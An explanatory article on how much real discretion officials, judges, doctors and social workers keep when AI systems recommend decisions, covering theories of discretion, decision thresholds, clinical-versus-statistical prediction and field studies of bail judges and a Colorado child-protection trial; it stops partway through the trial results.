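# Human discretion in acting on AI recommendations

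## What discretion is and where an AI recommendation enters a decision

Human discretion in acting on AI recommendations is the freedom a judge, doctor, caseworker or other decision-maker has to use their own judgment after an AI system has suggested what to do. Such recommendations are now common. Courts give judges risk scores for defendants, child protection agencies score incoming reports, and employers use software to rank applicants. In many of these settings the organisation leaves the final decision to a person, partly because the law often requires it and partly because people expect a human to notice when the system is wrong. The authority to make the final decision is not enough to ensure that the person will notice these errors.

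### Room inside rules

Discretion is room to choose, by one's own judgment, among the options that rules or a role permit. In *The Model of Rules*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) compared it to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only as the space that the surrounding ring leaves open. The term therefore applies to people who decide under standards set by someone else, not to people whom no authority binds.

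Dworkin thought lawyers used "discretion" in several senses, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set out with his examples. In one weak sense, someone has discretion when applying a standard takes judgment. A sergeant ordered to form a team of his most experienced soldiers, for example, has to work out who they are. In another weak sense, someone has discretion when nobody can reverse their decision, such as an umpire's call at second base. In the strong sense, someone has discretion when the authority's standards don't settle the decision, as when the sergeant may pick any five men. Others can still criticise his choice as foolish or spiteful, using standards that were not part of his orders.

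A single rule can involve all three kinds of discretion. Suppose a benefits office *may* suspend a payment where there is *good reason* to think that the claimant no longer qualifies. The officer must use judgment to decide whether there is "good reason". "May" lets her choose between suspending the payment, writing a letter and visiting, and her discretion over that choice is strong if the rules give no guidance on it. Her decision is also final if no one reviews it. If the office then uses software to judge whether there is "good reason", her decision can still be final, and to an outsider she looks as free as before.

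Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) gave the standard explanation of why officials are left some discretion. Street-level bureaucrats are the teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges who deal with the public directly and have wide latitude over benefits and sanctions. They are trained to respond to individuals, but their caseloads force them to process people in bulk. Lipsky argued that rules cannot eliminate their discretion, because many situations are too complicated to script and because the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. Aristotle used the term practical wisdom for the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. Adding rules does not reliably reduce discretion either. Welfare regulations, for example, were so long and changed so often that staff could enforce them only selectively.

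Lipsky's best example comes from the hospitals of the US Veterans Administration, which for years could not treat outpatients. One exception covered patients who needed tests before an expected admission. Doctors put many people on the pre-admission list whom the hospitals never admitted. When the administration finally allowed outpatient care, one hospital's list fell from 122 patients to 73 within five months, and 51 patients transferred directly to the new programme. Doctors had apparently been claiming to expect admissions so that they could give patients the outpatient care they thought right.

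*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) recounts Bovens and Zouridis's 2002 argument that computerisation moves discretion from front-line staff to the people who design the system. A caseworker can bend a written rule for one family, but an encoded rule softens only when someone redesigns the system. In *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, Goldsmith and Yang (2025) likewise describe AI as redistributing discretion across the levels of an institution. They also cite an older definition by Kenneth Davis, under which discretion covers a choice "among possible courses of action and inaction". Inaction matters here because a tool that ranks cases also determines which files nobody opens.

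### The right to decide and actual control

Economists have a precise way to separate a right to decide from control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the first formal authority and the second real authority. In their model a superior and a subordinate look for a good project. The superior learns what every project is worth with probability E, at a cost g(E) that rises with her effort. The subordinate learns it with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her favourite project, worth B to her. If she is not and he is, she accepts his proposal, which is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests coincide. Her expected payoff is:

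E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

The second term is the rubber stamp, which means accepting a proposal without reading it. An uninformed superior does best to accept her subordinate's proposal this way, because choosing blindly herself could turn out much worse. She keeps the right to overrule him, but when she rubber-stamps his proposals, he has the real authority. Overload and urgency shift more decisions to him because they leave her less chance to learn anything for herself.

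The model can also describe an official who receives recommendations from an AI system, with the official as the superior and the system as the subordinate. The fit is loose, since software has no career to advance, but α can stand for how closely the system's objective matches the office's proper aims, and E for the chance that the official knows enough about the case to disagree. Deference means adopting a recommendation without assessing the case oneself. On this model, deferring can be quite sensible for an individual official on a busy afternoon, but the office put her there as a check on the system, and it has no check when she defers.

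Recent writers have turned the distinction into conditions. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks, and actually override or escalate. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgment. According to that paper, a reviewer needs expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection by the organisation. These arguments are conceptual and include no measurements of how often the conditions fail. Green (2022), cited in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance*, surveyed forty-one policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that such oversight often fails to provide meaningful control.

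### What appears on the screen

How much remains for the official to judge depends heavily on the kind of output she receives.

A prediction estimates a fact or a probability without saying what to do. Suppose the benefits office's system puts the chance that a certain claimant no longer qualifies at 72%. The officer still has to decide what follows, and that turns on how bad each possible mistake is. Let W be the harm of suspending someone who does qualify, and L the loss from paying someone who does not. With p as the probability that the claimant no longer qualifies, suspension has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)·W is smaller than p·L, which is the same as:

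p > W / (W + L)

If the two mistakes count equally, the threshold is 50% and the officer should suspend. If cutting off a family that qualifies is nine times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold is 90% and she should keep paying. More data about the claimant would not settle which weighting is right.

A recommendation is a statement, explicit or implied, of what the person should do. The word "suspend" on the screen reflects both the 72% and someone's judgment about W and L, which the officer may never see. A red flag on every score above 50% also reflects such a judgment, though it looks like a prediction. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation, so the officer cannot override a bare prediction unless her office customarily attaches an action to the score. *Professionals, discretion and public sector reform in the UK*, an article on teachers and social workers,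 distinguishes discretion over rules, tasks and values. In those terms, a hidden threshold removes a choice about values and leaves the officer with tasks such as making the phone calls, sending the letter and signing the decision.

An explanation adds reasons for the output, such as two returned letters and a new bank account. The officer can check these against the file, but they explain only the system's score. Even a perfect explanation of a 72% score would omit any fact the system never received. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* notes that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI.

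An AI agent, a system that carries out a multi-step task on its own, can draft the whole analysis. It searches the records, picks out the facts, sets out the options, argues for one and writes the letter to the claimant. The officer's role is to approve the draft. She can check anything, but she would have to repeat the search to find what the draft left out.

The companies that build AI have gone furthest in this direction. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) distinguishes direction-setting (choosing which questions to investigate) from authorization (approving steps that would be severe or hard to reverse if wrong), and reports that people at these companies still make the consequential approvals. At the AI developer Anthropic, however, people review little of the agents' everyday activity. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and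 people read about 50 of them.

### One decision from start to finish

The claimant with the 72% score has been staying with her sister since an operation, which is why letters sent to her came back. She told an officer this by phone, but nobody entered the call in the system. She still qualifies.

Someone has usually framed the question before the officer looks at a case. If she started from the file, she might ask what is going on in the household, and she could send a letter, visit or suspend. On the screen she can only choose whether to suspend, although the rule still permits a visit. Someone has also chosen which cases she sees. The UK Home Office's IPIC tool, for example, ranks immigration cases by priority. In the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the British information regulator on a request for documents, the Home Office maintains that IPIC only recommends which case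 a caseworker should take up, and never whether to grant or refuse an application. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* points to training materials that mention recommendations on bail conditions and deportations. The regulator accepted the Home Office's account, but even on that account the ranking influences who faces enforcement first.

The AI system next affects what evidence the officer sees, which is a summary with the returned letters and the new bank account. The phone call is private information, a fact about the case that a person has and the AI system does not. It helps the claimant only if the officer who took the call also gets the case and connects the two. A colleague would see no sign that the summary was missing anything. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), a commentary on AI in business, describes the same problem with shortlists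 and credit scores, where the system has already ranked the options and filtered the evidence by the time a manager clicks "approve".

The default determines what happens if the officer does nothing. If a recommendation to stop a payment takes effect on Friday unless she intervenes, being away until then has the same effect as following it. A default can also work by making one response take more effort than the other. According to Privacy International, officials using IPIC must write an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. The Home Office told the regulator that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations, that it sets no targets for either response, and that an accepted recommendation has no effect until someone enters the action in the casework system. Both accounts may well be accurate, since staff can have full permission to refuse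 even if the form makes refusing slower.

Permission to depart from a recommendation is less useful to an officer who lacks the time to review the case. Suppose she has 60 cases and a seven-hour day, or seven minutes a case, but needs twenty minutes to read a file properly. She could read only 21 files, even if she did nothing else. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, her E cannot rise much above a third, however conscientious she is. The faster the system works, the more pressure there is to shorten her reviews further. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic found sessions with its model Claude are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input.

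Suppose next that accepting a recommendation takes one click and overriding it takes a supervisor's consent. Even if the supervisor agrees nearly every time, the officer will probably ask only when she is sure, and accept the system's recommendation in doubtful cases. If the supervisor can refuse, the officer can only propose an override.

Last, somebody answers for the result. The officer signs the decision whether or not she follows the recommendation. If she accepts it and the payment is stopped wrongly, she can say she followed the procedure, but if she keeps paying and the claimant turns out not to qualify, the record shows that she departed from the recommendation. The prospect of blame puts pressure on her to accept, in addition to any automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it.

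Organisations can misjudge whether their decisions are automated. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) summarises the same British regulator's inquiry into automated recruitment tools. Most employers thought the tools only supported their decisions, but the regulator found that in practice the employers were making solely automated decisions, without meaningful human involvement. Meaningful involvement is the legal test of whether a person took part in a decision or just approved the output.

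### Two officials with the same agreement rate

A manager cannot tell whether staff still use their judgment just from how often they agree with the system. The override rate adds no information, because it is 100% minus the agreement rate.

Two hypothetical officials, Pratt and Lund, each handle 100 cases and accept the AI recommendation in 90. Pratt reads every file and reaches her own view, which differs from the recommendation in ten cases. Lund opens no files. He rejects ten recommendations more or less at random because his manager has started asking about staff who never reject any. Only Lund's acceptances are deference, and his overrides involve no more judgment than his acceptances do.

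The difference affects the results. Suppose ten of the 100 recommendations were mistaken, and Pratt overrides eight of those and two correct ones. She ends with four wrong decisions. Lund, who rejects recommendations at random, catches one mistake on average and rejects nine correct recommendations, which leaves him with 18 wrong decisions. Accepting every recommendation would have left him with only ten.

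Most real officials fall between the two. If an official examines a share s of the cases, disagrees in a share d of those, and accepts the rest unread, the agreement rate is 1 − s·d. Pratt's 90% comes from s = 1 and d = 0.1. An official who reads one file in five and disagrees with half of what she reads also agrees 90% of the time. The agreement rate also depends on the system and the caseload. If the system is good and the cases are easy, even the most careful official will agree with nearly every recommendation.

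Counting errors, as in the example, works only where someone can later establish the right answer. Many of these decisions are judgment calls between defensible options that the evidence alone does not settle, so errors cannot be counted this way. Ordinary records also help little. Goldsmith and Yang cite a study by Jorna and Wagenaar of Dutch subsidy allocation, in which the monitoring system recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they had used.

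A more informative test holds the case fixed and varies the system's output. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, uses the term algorithmic sensitivity for whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same person, regardless of whether the human or the algorithm is right. If Lund gets the same file with the opposite recommendation, his decision usually flips, while Pratt's usually stays about the same. Pratt's should sometimes change, because a score can carry real information that a careful reader would give some weight. The test therefore measures how much the output affects the decision, not how well Pratt judges.

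## When overriding a recommendation improves the decision

Overriding a recommendation improves decisions only if the person does better than the system in the cases where the two disagree. Even if the system makes mistakes and the person has long experience, the person still has to pick out the cases where the system is wrong. A century of research suggests that this is hard even for experts.

### Meehl and the broken leg

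The American psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early research in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, a specialist weighs the case in her head. In statistical prediction, a rule turns the recorded facts into a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. Meehl assumed that the specialist and the rule had the same information and faced a question with only a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner would offend again after release. He concluded that under these conditions the rule would never do worse than the specialist.

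*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts an early comparison of statistical and expert prediction, made in Illinois in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men who came before the parole board by giving them one point for each of 21 favourable factors. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his score with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. The score was right for 86% of the men it predicted would keep to their parole and 51% of those it predicted would violate it. The corresponding figures were 85% and 30% for the first psychiatrist and 80% and 51% for the second, although both could answer "uncertain".

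Later reviews had similar results. Recht cites a 2000 review by Grove and colleagues that covered 136 predictions. The mechanical method was clearly better in 46% of them, the two were about equal in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly better in less than 6%. In a 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, which covered 48 predictions, clinicians did better in 10%.

Recht argues that this result follows almost automatically from scoring forecasters on their average. Sort people into groups, so that everyone in group x has the same recorded facts. Let n be the size of a group, N the total number of people, and q the share of the group for whom the outcome happens. If S(p, 1) is the penalty for forecasting p when the outcome happens, and S(p, 0) the penalty when it does not, the average penalty is the sum over all groups of:

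(n / N) · [q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0)]

The best forecast for each group depends only on q and the penalties. A clinician who treats two people in the same group differently has no recorded fact on which to base the difference, so she cannot expect to do better than a rule based on q. This is true only if past rates hold in future. Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay unchanged for decades although they lose their accuracy within years. Staff who notice this drift have good reason to distrust the score, but updating it for everyone is better than overriding it, because overrides correct only the cases that somebody catches.

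A person can improve on a recommendation when they know a relevant fact that it doesn't take into account. In Meehl's example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg, which isn't in the table. He would go much less often on Fridays with a broken leg, so anyone who knows about it should forecast that he will stay at home. Meehl accepted that clinicians could spot such facts, but he insisted that someone should count how often they were right when they claimed to have spotted one.

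Researchers have found that people too often treat a case as an exception to a statistical forecast. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl reviewed the evidence in 1989 and concluded that clinicians who can override a statistical forecast introduce more errors than they correct. More recently, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

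This can happen even to someone with real skill at spotting exceptions. Suppose the table is right on 90 Fridays out of 100, and a friend of Glotz overrides it on 20 of them. She catches six of his ten absences but wrongly predicts an absence on 14 of the 90 Fridays when he goes. She is nearly four times as likely to predict an absence when he stays home, so her predictions are plainly better than guesses. Yet she makes 18 mistakes (14 false alarms and four missed absences), while the table alone would have made ten. Overriding a yes-or-no forecast reduces mistakes only if more than half of the overrides are right. Since the table is wrong one time in ten, she has to find Fridays on which it is wrong more than five times as often as usual.

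### Three grounds for an override

The most familiar reason to override a recommendation is that the person has information the algorithm lacks, such as the broken leg, provided that it is true and bears on the outcome. Child protection offers many examples. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) studied teams of social workers who decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. An algorithm scored each child from 1 to 20 using past child welfare records. The teams also had the caller's current allegation and what the agency knew from earlier investigations, including details that the scores did not reflect.

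A person can also have good reason to depart from a prediction she believes when the system was built to serve a different goal. The score in Grimon and Mills's study estimated the chance that the agency would place a child in foster care within two years. The developers chose that outcome because it was one of the firmer signs of serious concern in the agency's own records. But the agency exists to keep children safe, and a child whom a neighbour is hurting may be in danger but unlikely to go into care. The social workers also considered fairness between groups and what the law would let the agency do next. Another such reason is Aristotle's equity, which corrects a general rule in a case its makers did not foresee. However, the goal has to be one that the office is there to pursue, which rules out an official's wish to punish a rude claimant.

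The last reason to override a recommendation is that a prediction of harm does not show whether intervening would help. Suppose an agency can visit one of two families. In the first, the risk of harm is 40%, and a visit would lower it only to 38% because the agency has already tried everything it has to offer. In the second, the risk is 20%, and a visit would lower it to 10%. If the agency ranks families by risk, it will visit the first, but 100 such visits would prevent two harms, while 100 visits to families like the second would prevent ten. Grimon and Mills suggest that the social workers they studied were distinguishing between a child's risk and the benefit of intervening. This would explain why children's outcomes improved even though workers with the tool did not investigate more of the high-scoring children.

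Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, built a mathematical model of this problem for homelessness services. By default, a scarce housing place goes to whichever of two households is worse off. A caseworker can give it to the other household instead, and the gain from doing so is:

Δ = max(0, I₂ − I₁)

Here I₁ is how much the place would improve the worse-off household's welfare, and I₂ is the same figure for the other household. If improvement is unrelated to how badly off a household is, the default picks the household that would gain less half the time. With N households, it picks the one that would gain most one time in N.

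In the model, the caseworker has a limited number of overrides, so she should use one only if the gain exceeds what she could expect from saving it. Suppose she has one override left and two decisions to make, and that half of all decisions offer no gain while the other half offer ten units on average. Saving the override is then worth five units, so she should pass up a gain of four on the first decision. If most gains are small but a few are enormous, as when a place averts an imminent crisis, she should be even more willing to save it.

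Two of the model's assumptions favor overriding. Its caseworker knows exactly how much each person would gain, but a real one has to guess, and could be as overconfident about who will benefit as clinicians are about broken-leg cases. The model also treats the larger total improvement as the better result. A city might deliberately give places to the worst-off, knowing that others would gain more, and overrides that shifted places to those people would defeat its policy.

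### How strong a new fact has to be

Suppose a score puts the risk of harm to a child at 10%. The agency regards missing a harm as four times as bad as a needless investigation. By the same formula as in the benefits office, and assuming that an investigation would prevent the harm, investigating is better when the risk is above:

1 / (1 + 4) = 20%

At 10%, the system recommends no investigation.

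A social worker then hears from the school nurse that the child has stopped changing for sports lessons. Suppose the nurse would report this in 30% of families where harm follows and 10% of families where it does not. Of 1,000 families with a 10% score, 100 will see harm and 900 will not, so she would report it for 30 families in the first group and 90 in the second. The risk in a family with such a report is 30 out of 120, or 25%, which is above the threshold and justifies the override.

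Now suppose the change is only 1.5 times as likely in harmful cases, so that the nurse would report it in 15% of them and still in 10% of the others. The risk is then 15 out of 105, about 14%, and the worker should accept the recommendation, even though she has learned something relevant that the system does not know. In general, if the score puts the risk at p and a missed harm counts C times as much as a needless investigation, the fact has to be more than this many times as likely in harmful cases:

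(1 − p) / (C·p)

With a 10% risk and C = 4, that comes to 2.25. A worker who overrides the recommendation because of every worrying detail will often mistake minor details for decisive ones.

A fact already included in the score gives the worker no reason to adjust it. If she opens the file and finds that the police came to the house last year, she may be alarmed, but the 10% is already the rate among families with such a record, so adjusting for the visit would count it twice. Partial overlap is harder to handle. A neighbour's story about shouting on the same night adds a little information, but much less than it would if the score included nothing about that night. The worker always has to compare families whose recorded facts are the same, so she needs to know which facts the score uses. Grimon and Mills think that a clear understanding of the score's inputs helped their social workers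 use it well.

If only the weights change, so that a missed harm counts just twice as much as a needless investigation, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. The nurse's report still raises the risk to 25%, which no longer justifies an investigation. To justify one, the reported fact would have to be more than 4.5 times as likely in harmful cases as in harmless ones.

The agency could check whether the nurse's report is three times as likely in harmful cases by following up similar families. A worker who has that figure wrong has made a factual error, of the kind Meehl wanted someone to check. As in the benefits office, however, evidence cannot settle the choice of weights, so a worker who accepts the figure but gives more weight to needless investigations disagrees about values. If the agency has settled on a weight of four, she is departing from its policy, which may or may not be within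 her discretion.

The two kinds of disagreement can lead to identical decisions. Suppose a worker accepts the weight of four but believes that investigations prevent only half of the harms they are meant to prevent. Her threshold is 1/(1 + ½ × 4), which is also 33%. Neither she nor the colleague who uses a weight of two would investigate a family with a 25% risk. A trial of investigations could prove her wrong but would not bear on her colleague's reason, so a record of the decision is much more useful if it includes the reason.

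### What remains as AI improves

Whether a person has information that a system lacks depends on what the system can take in, and systems can now take in far more than they used to. Meehl thought clinicians might be indispensable for turning a patient's expression or behaviour into data that a rule could use. Recht points out that language models can now process detailed health records. A caseworker who overrides a score because of something in the notes may soon find that the system has processed the notes more thoroughly than she has.

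AI systems can also request missing information. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King of Microsoft AI said in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026).

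*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the test works. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. One language model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. Another compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if the treatment would be largely the same. The test also tracks the estimated cost of each investigation. MAI-DxO is a language model playing five roles, including one that looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and one that objects to expensive tests of little value.

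According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases. Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. This second comparison matters more for ordinary practice, because generalists would normally refer the strangest cases to specialists, and the study did not include specialist teams. An older OpenAI model, o1, also outperformed physicians in another *Science* study, on tasks that included real emergency department cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026).

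Questions can give an AI system information that only the doctor would otherwise have, as one of Nori and colleagues' cases shows. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. A language model working without MAI-DxO's roles suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered early on that the patient might have swallowed something in the hospital, and asked about hand sanitizer. The simulated patient admitted drinking it, and the total cost, including confirming the diagnosis, was $795. Learning about the sanitizer at the bedside would have given a doctor an excellent reason to override the first system, but not MAI-DxO, which already had that information.

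This goes well beyond Meehl's contest. He thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions, and here the system chose its own questions and could name any disease. But the study kept his condition that both sides have access to the same information. Doctors and the system could query the same file, and when the published case lacked a finding, the model answering the queries made up one that fit the case. Real patients may tell a nurse they have known for years things they would not tell a screen, or may not know which detail matters. The simulation therefore could not measure how often a doctor knows something that the system cannot find out. It also did not measure patients' outcomes. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients would talk to MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently, which should better test how much context the system still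 misses.

Some context will probably still go unrecorded, such as what an official sees on a home visit or a promise someone made in a corridor. But she could often tell the system and ask for a new recommendation, and would need to override only if it handled the new fact badly or couldn't accept it. As predictions become sharper, justifying an override also takes stronger evidence. If a better system puts the risk to the child at 2% rather than 10%, a new fact has to be more than 12 times as likely in harmful cases as in harmless ones to bring the risk above 20%. A broken leg would still justify an override, but few worrying details would. Good overrides based on private information should therefore become rarer but not disappear.

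A system that predicts harm almost perfectly may still be poor at predicting which harms a visit would prevent, because nobody can observe the same family both with and without a visit. An AI system could learn which harms visits prevent from trials that assign visits at random, but more of the usual records alone will not be enough.

As predictions move closer to 0% or 100%, some disagreements over values also affect fewer cases. A dispute over whether to set a threshold at 20% or 33%, for example, matters only for cases that fall between the two. Other conflicts remain even when the facts are certain. A patient with a definite diagnosis may still have to choose between a painful operation and living with the disease. The Microsoft test scores accuracy and cost, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would also have to consider discomfort, risk and waiting times. EconoTimes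 reports that a cheaper version of MAI-DxO scored 81% on the complex cases, but it takes a value judgment, not a benchmark score, to settle whether two more correct diagnoses in every hundred are worth the additional tests.

An AI system can ask a patient what matters to her and fit its recommendation to her answer. A doctor who then overrides it for her sake needs some reason to think it misunderstood her. In child protection, the family, the child and the public may weigh the possible outcomes differently, and asking each of them does not produce a single weighting. Someone with authority still has to choose one, and a worker with discretion over that choice can have grounds to override the system even if she fully accepts its predictions.

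## What judges and child protection workers did with the final say

Field studies of people who have the final say over an algorithm conflict less than they appear to, because they compared the human decisions with different alternatives. In one American city, most bail judges would have done better to release defendants in the order of their risk scores. In a Colorado county, child protection teams who could see a risk score seem to have kept children safer than teams who could not. In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, workers often disregarded scores that were wrong.

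### Bail judges against the algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied 37,855 bail cases that came before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Bail judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, these judges had to release most defendants while minimising pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime. They could not pursue any other aim. For each defendant, they received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation. The algorithm recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. The judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release.

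When a judge jails a defendant against the algorithm's advice, no one learns whether he would have returned to court. This makes it hard to tell whether these overrides were right. It also makes the algorithm hard to assess, because it would have released some of the people the judges jailed. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all the jailed defendants would have behaved well or that all would have misbehaved.

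The economists got round this by using the court's rota, which assigns people arrested at the same time and place to judges almost at random. The judges therefore see similar defendants, and some release nearly all of them. Suppose that judges who release 80% of defendants see 12% of them misbehave, and judges who release 90% see 13%. Extending that trend suggests that 14% would misbehave if a judge released everyone. The economists did this for all defendants, and then for those at or below each of a range of risk scores. This let them estimate how much misconduct would follow if the court released everyone at or below a given score.

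They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

M is the share of released defendants who later misbehave. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, M(algorithm) is the rate among the 80% with the lowest scores. Holding the release rate fixed separates skill from leniency. If a judge overrides the algorithm only because she tolerates more risk than its designers, she still releases people in the order of their scores, and her Δ is zero. Her Δ is positive only if the defendants she releases misbehave more often than the same number of defendants with the lowest scores.

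For an estimated 90% of the judges (standard error 6 percentage points), defendant misconduct was higher than it would have been under the algorithm. The average difference across all the judges was 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of the judges (standard error 14 percentage points) did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people at random.

The estimated rates of misbehavior help explain the lottery result. The extrapolation suggests that 14.7% of all defendants would misbehave if released, and 15.9% of those the judges released did. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those they jailed would have misbehaved. The 9% figure is very uncertain, and the two groups may have been about equally risky, but even then the judges would have been no better than chance at choosing whom to detain.

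All of this depends on the extrapolation, but when the economists extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The judges also did no better when the economists counted only violent arrests, or weighted each offence by its cost to society, so it is unlikely that they were just concentrating on the crimes that matter most. The city's algorithm was a simple points system. Against a more sophisticated machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%.

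### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, so this was not just luck.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar scores and records. To find out what differed, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm also had. The better judges' actual decisions led to less misconduct than the predicted ones would have, while the weaker judges' decisions led to more. Both groups were apparently reacting to information the algorithm didn't have, which helped the better judges and misled the others.

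The algorithm ignored several facts in the reports. Weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants who had an out-of-state address or no telephone, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release defendants whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to the community, although these did predict misconduct. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the weaker ones put more weight on race when deciding whether to set money bail, and the better ones put more on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

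Weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. After dealing with a person accused of committing a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they lowered their release rate for other defendants by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate barely changed after such cases.

The two groups of judges did not differ in years of experience, political affiliation or whether they had a law degree. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

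Private information may not explain all of the better judges' advantage. They attached conditions such as drug treatment and supervision to release more often, whereas the weaker judges relied more on money bail. If treatment itself prevents misconduct, then part of the better judges' advantage came from ordering it rather than from choosing the right people to release.

The estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to show which of them beat the algorithm. A court that relied on these estimates to let only its best judges override the algorithm would pick some of the wrong judges.

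### Courts with other aims and other tools

Bail is an unusually clean test because the law recognises only one aim, whereas judges who pass sentence also consider how much the offender is to blame. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened when Virginia gave its judges risk scores for people convicted of felonies. The judges clearly used the scores, since defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones. Yet Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

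Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient with young defendants, who are among the most likely to reoffend. Courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less culpable. This leniency would look like a prediction error if only later crimes were counted, but the judges may have known the risk and accepted it. In simulations where judges always followed the algorithm, the largest change was that defendants under 23 went to prison more often relative to everyone else. Whether that would be an improvement depends on the purpose of punishment.

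A legitimate second aim does not excuse every override, however. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk assessment in criminal courts and report that Virginia judges who departed from the algorithm's advice tended to give longer sentences to Black defendants, a pattern that no accepted purpose of sentencing explains.

The review concludes that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. Its authors chose studies through targeted searches and their own knowledge of the field, not a systematic search, and nearly all the evidence is American. The strongest study they describe is a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score. The court followed the score's recommendations 70% of the time when it had them, but error rates did not differ significantly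 from those in cases without the score. Grimon and Mills note that this trial evaluated only one judge.

The trial also provides a counterexample to the mid-Atlantic findings. The score's recommendations misclassified more defendants than decisions made without it, and would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily often. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe another study, by Ashesh Rambachan, which made fewer assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. That estimate is a minimum and uses different data, so it does not contradict the 90% figure. But the 90% figure comes from one city and one algorithm, and other courts could differ a great deal.

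### A trial in Colorado

The best evidence that people can use a score well comes from the child protection study by Grimon and Mills. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers in a large Colorado county reviewed the latest maltreatment reports. They read out the caller's allegation, looked up the family's records, and talked until they agreed on whether to investigate. They investigated about 30% of the children.

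For 17 months from November 2020, the researchers randomly assigned which households would have a score available. The trial covered 4,681 children, who appeared in 2,832 reports. When a score was available, the team could look it up after hearing the allegation, but they didn't have to, and they faced no penalty for ignoring it. The teams' notes mention the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. A household that was reported again stayed in its original group, so the trial compared families who always had a score available with families who never did.

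The researchers judged the results by children's later hospital visits, which neither the teams nor the algorithm controlled. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 per 100 children to 13. If the score had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time, so the result falls just short of the usual 5% standard. An index combining six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which just meets that standard (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six components in advance, but not how they would combine them. The number of children in the worst 1% on this index fell by 60%, but the researchers had not planned to test this outcome.

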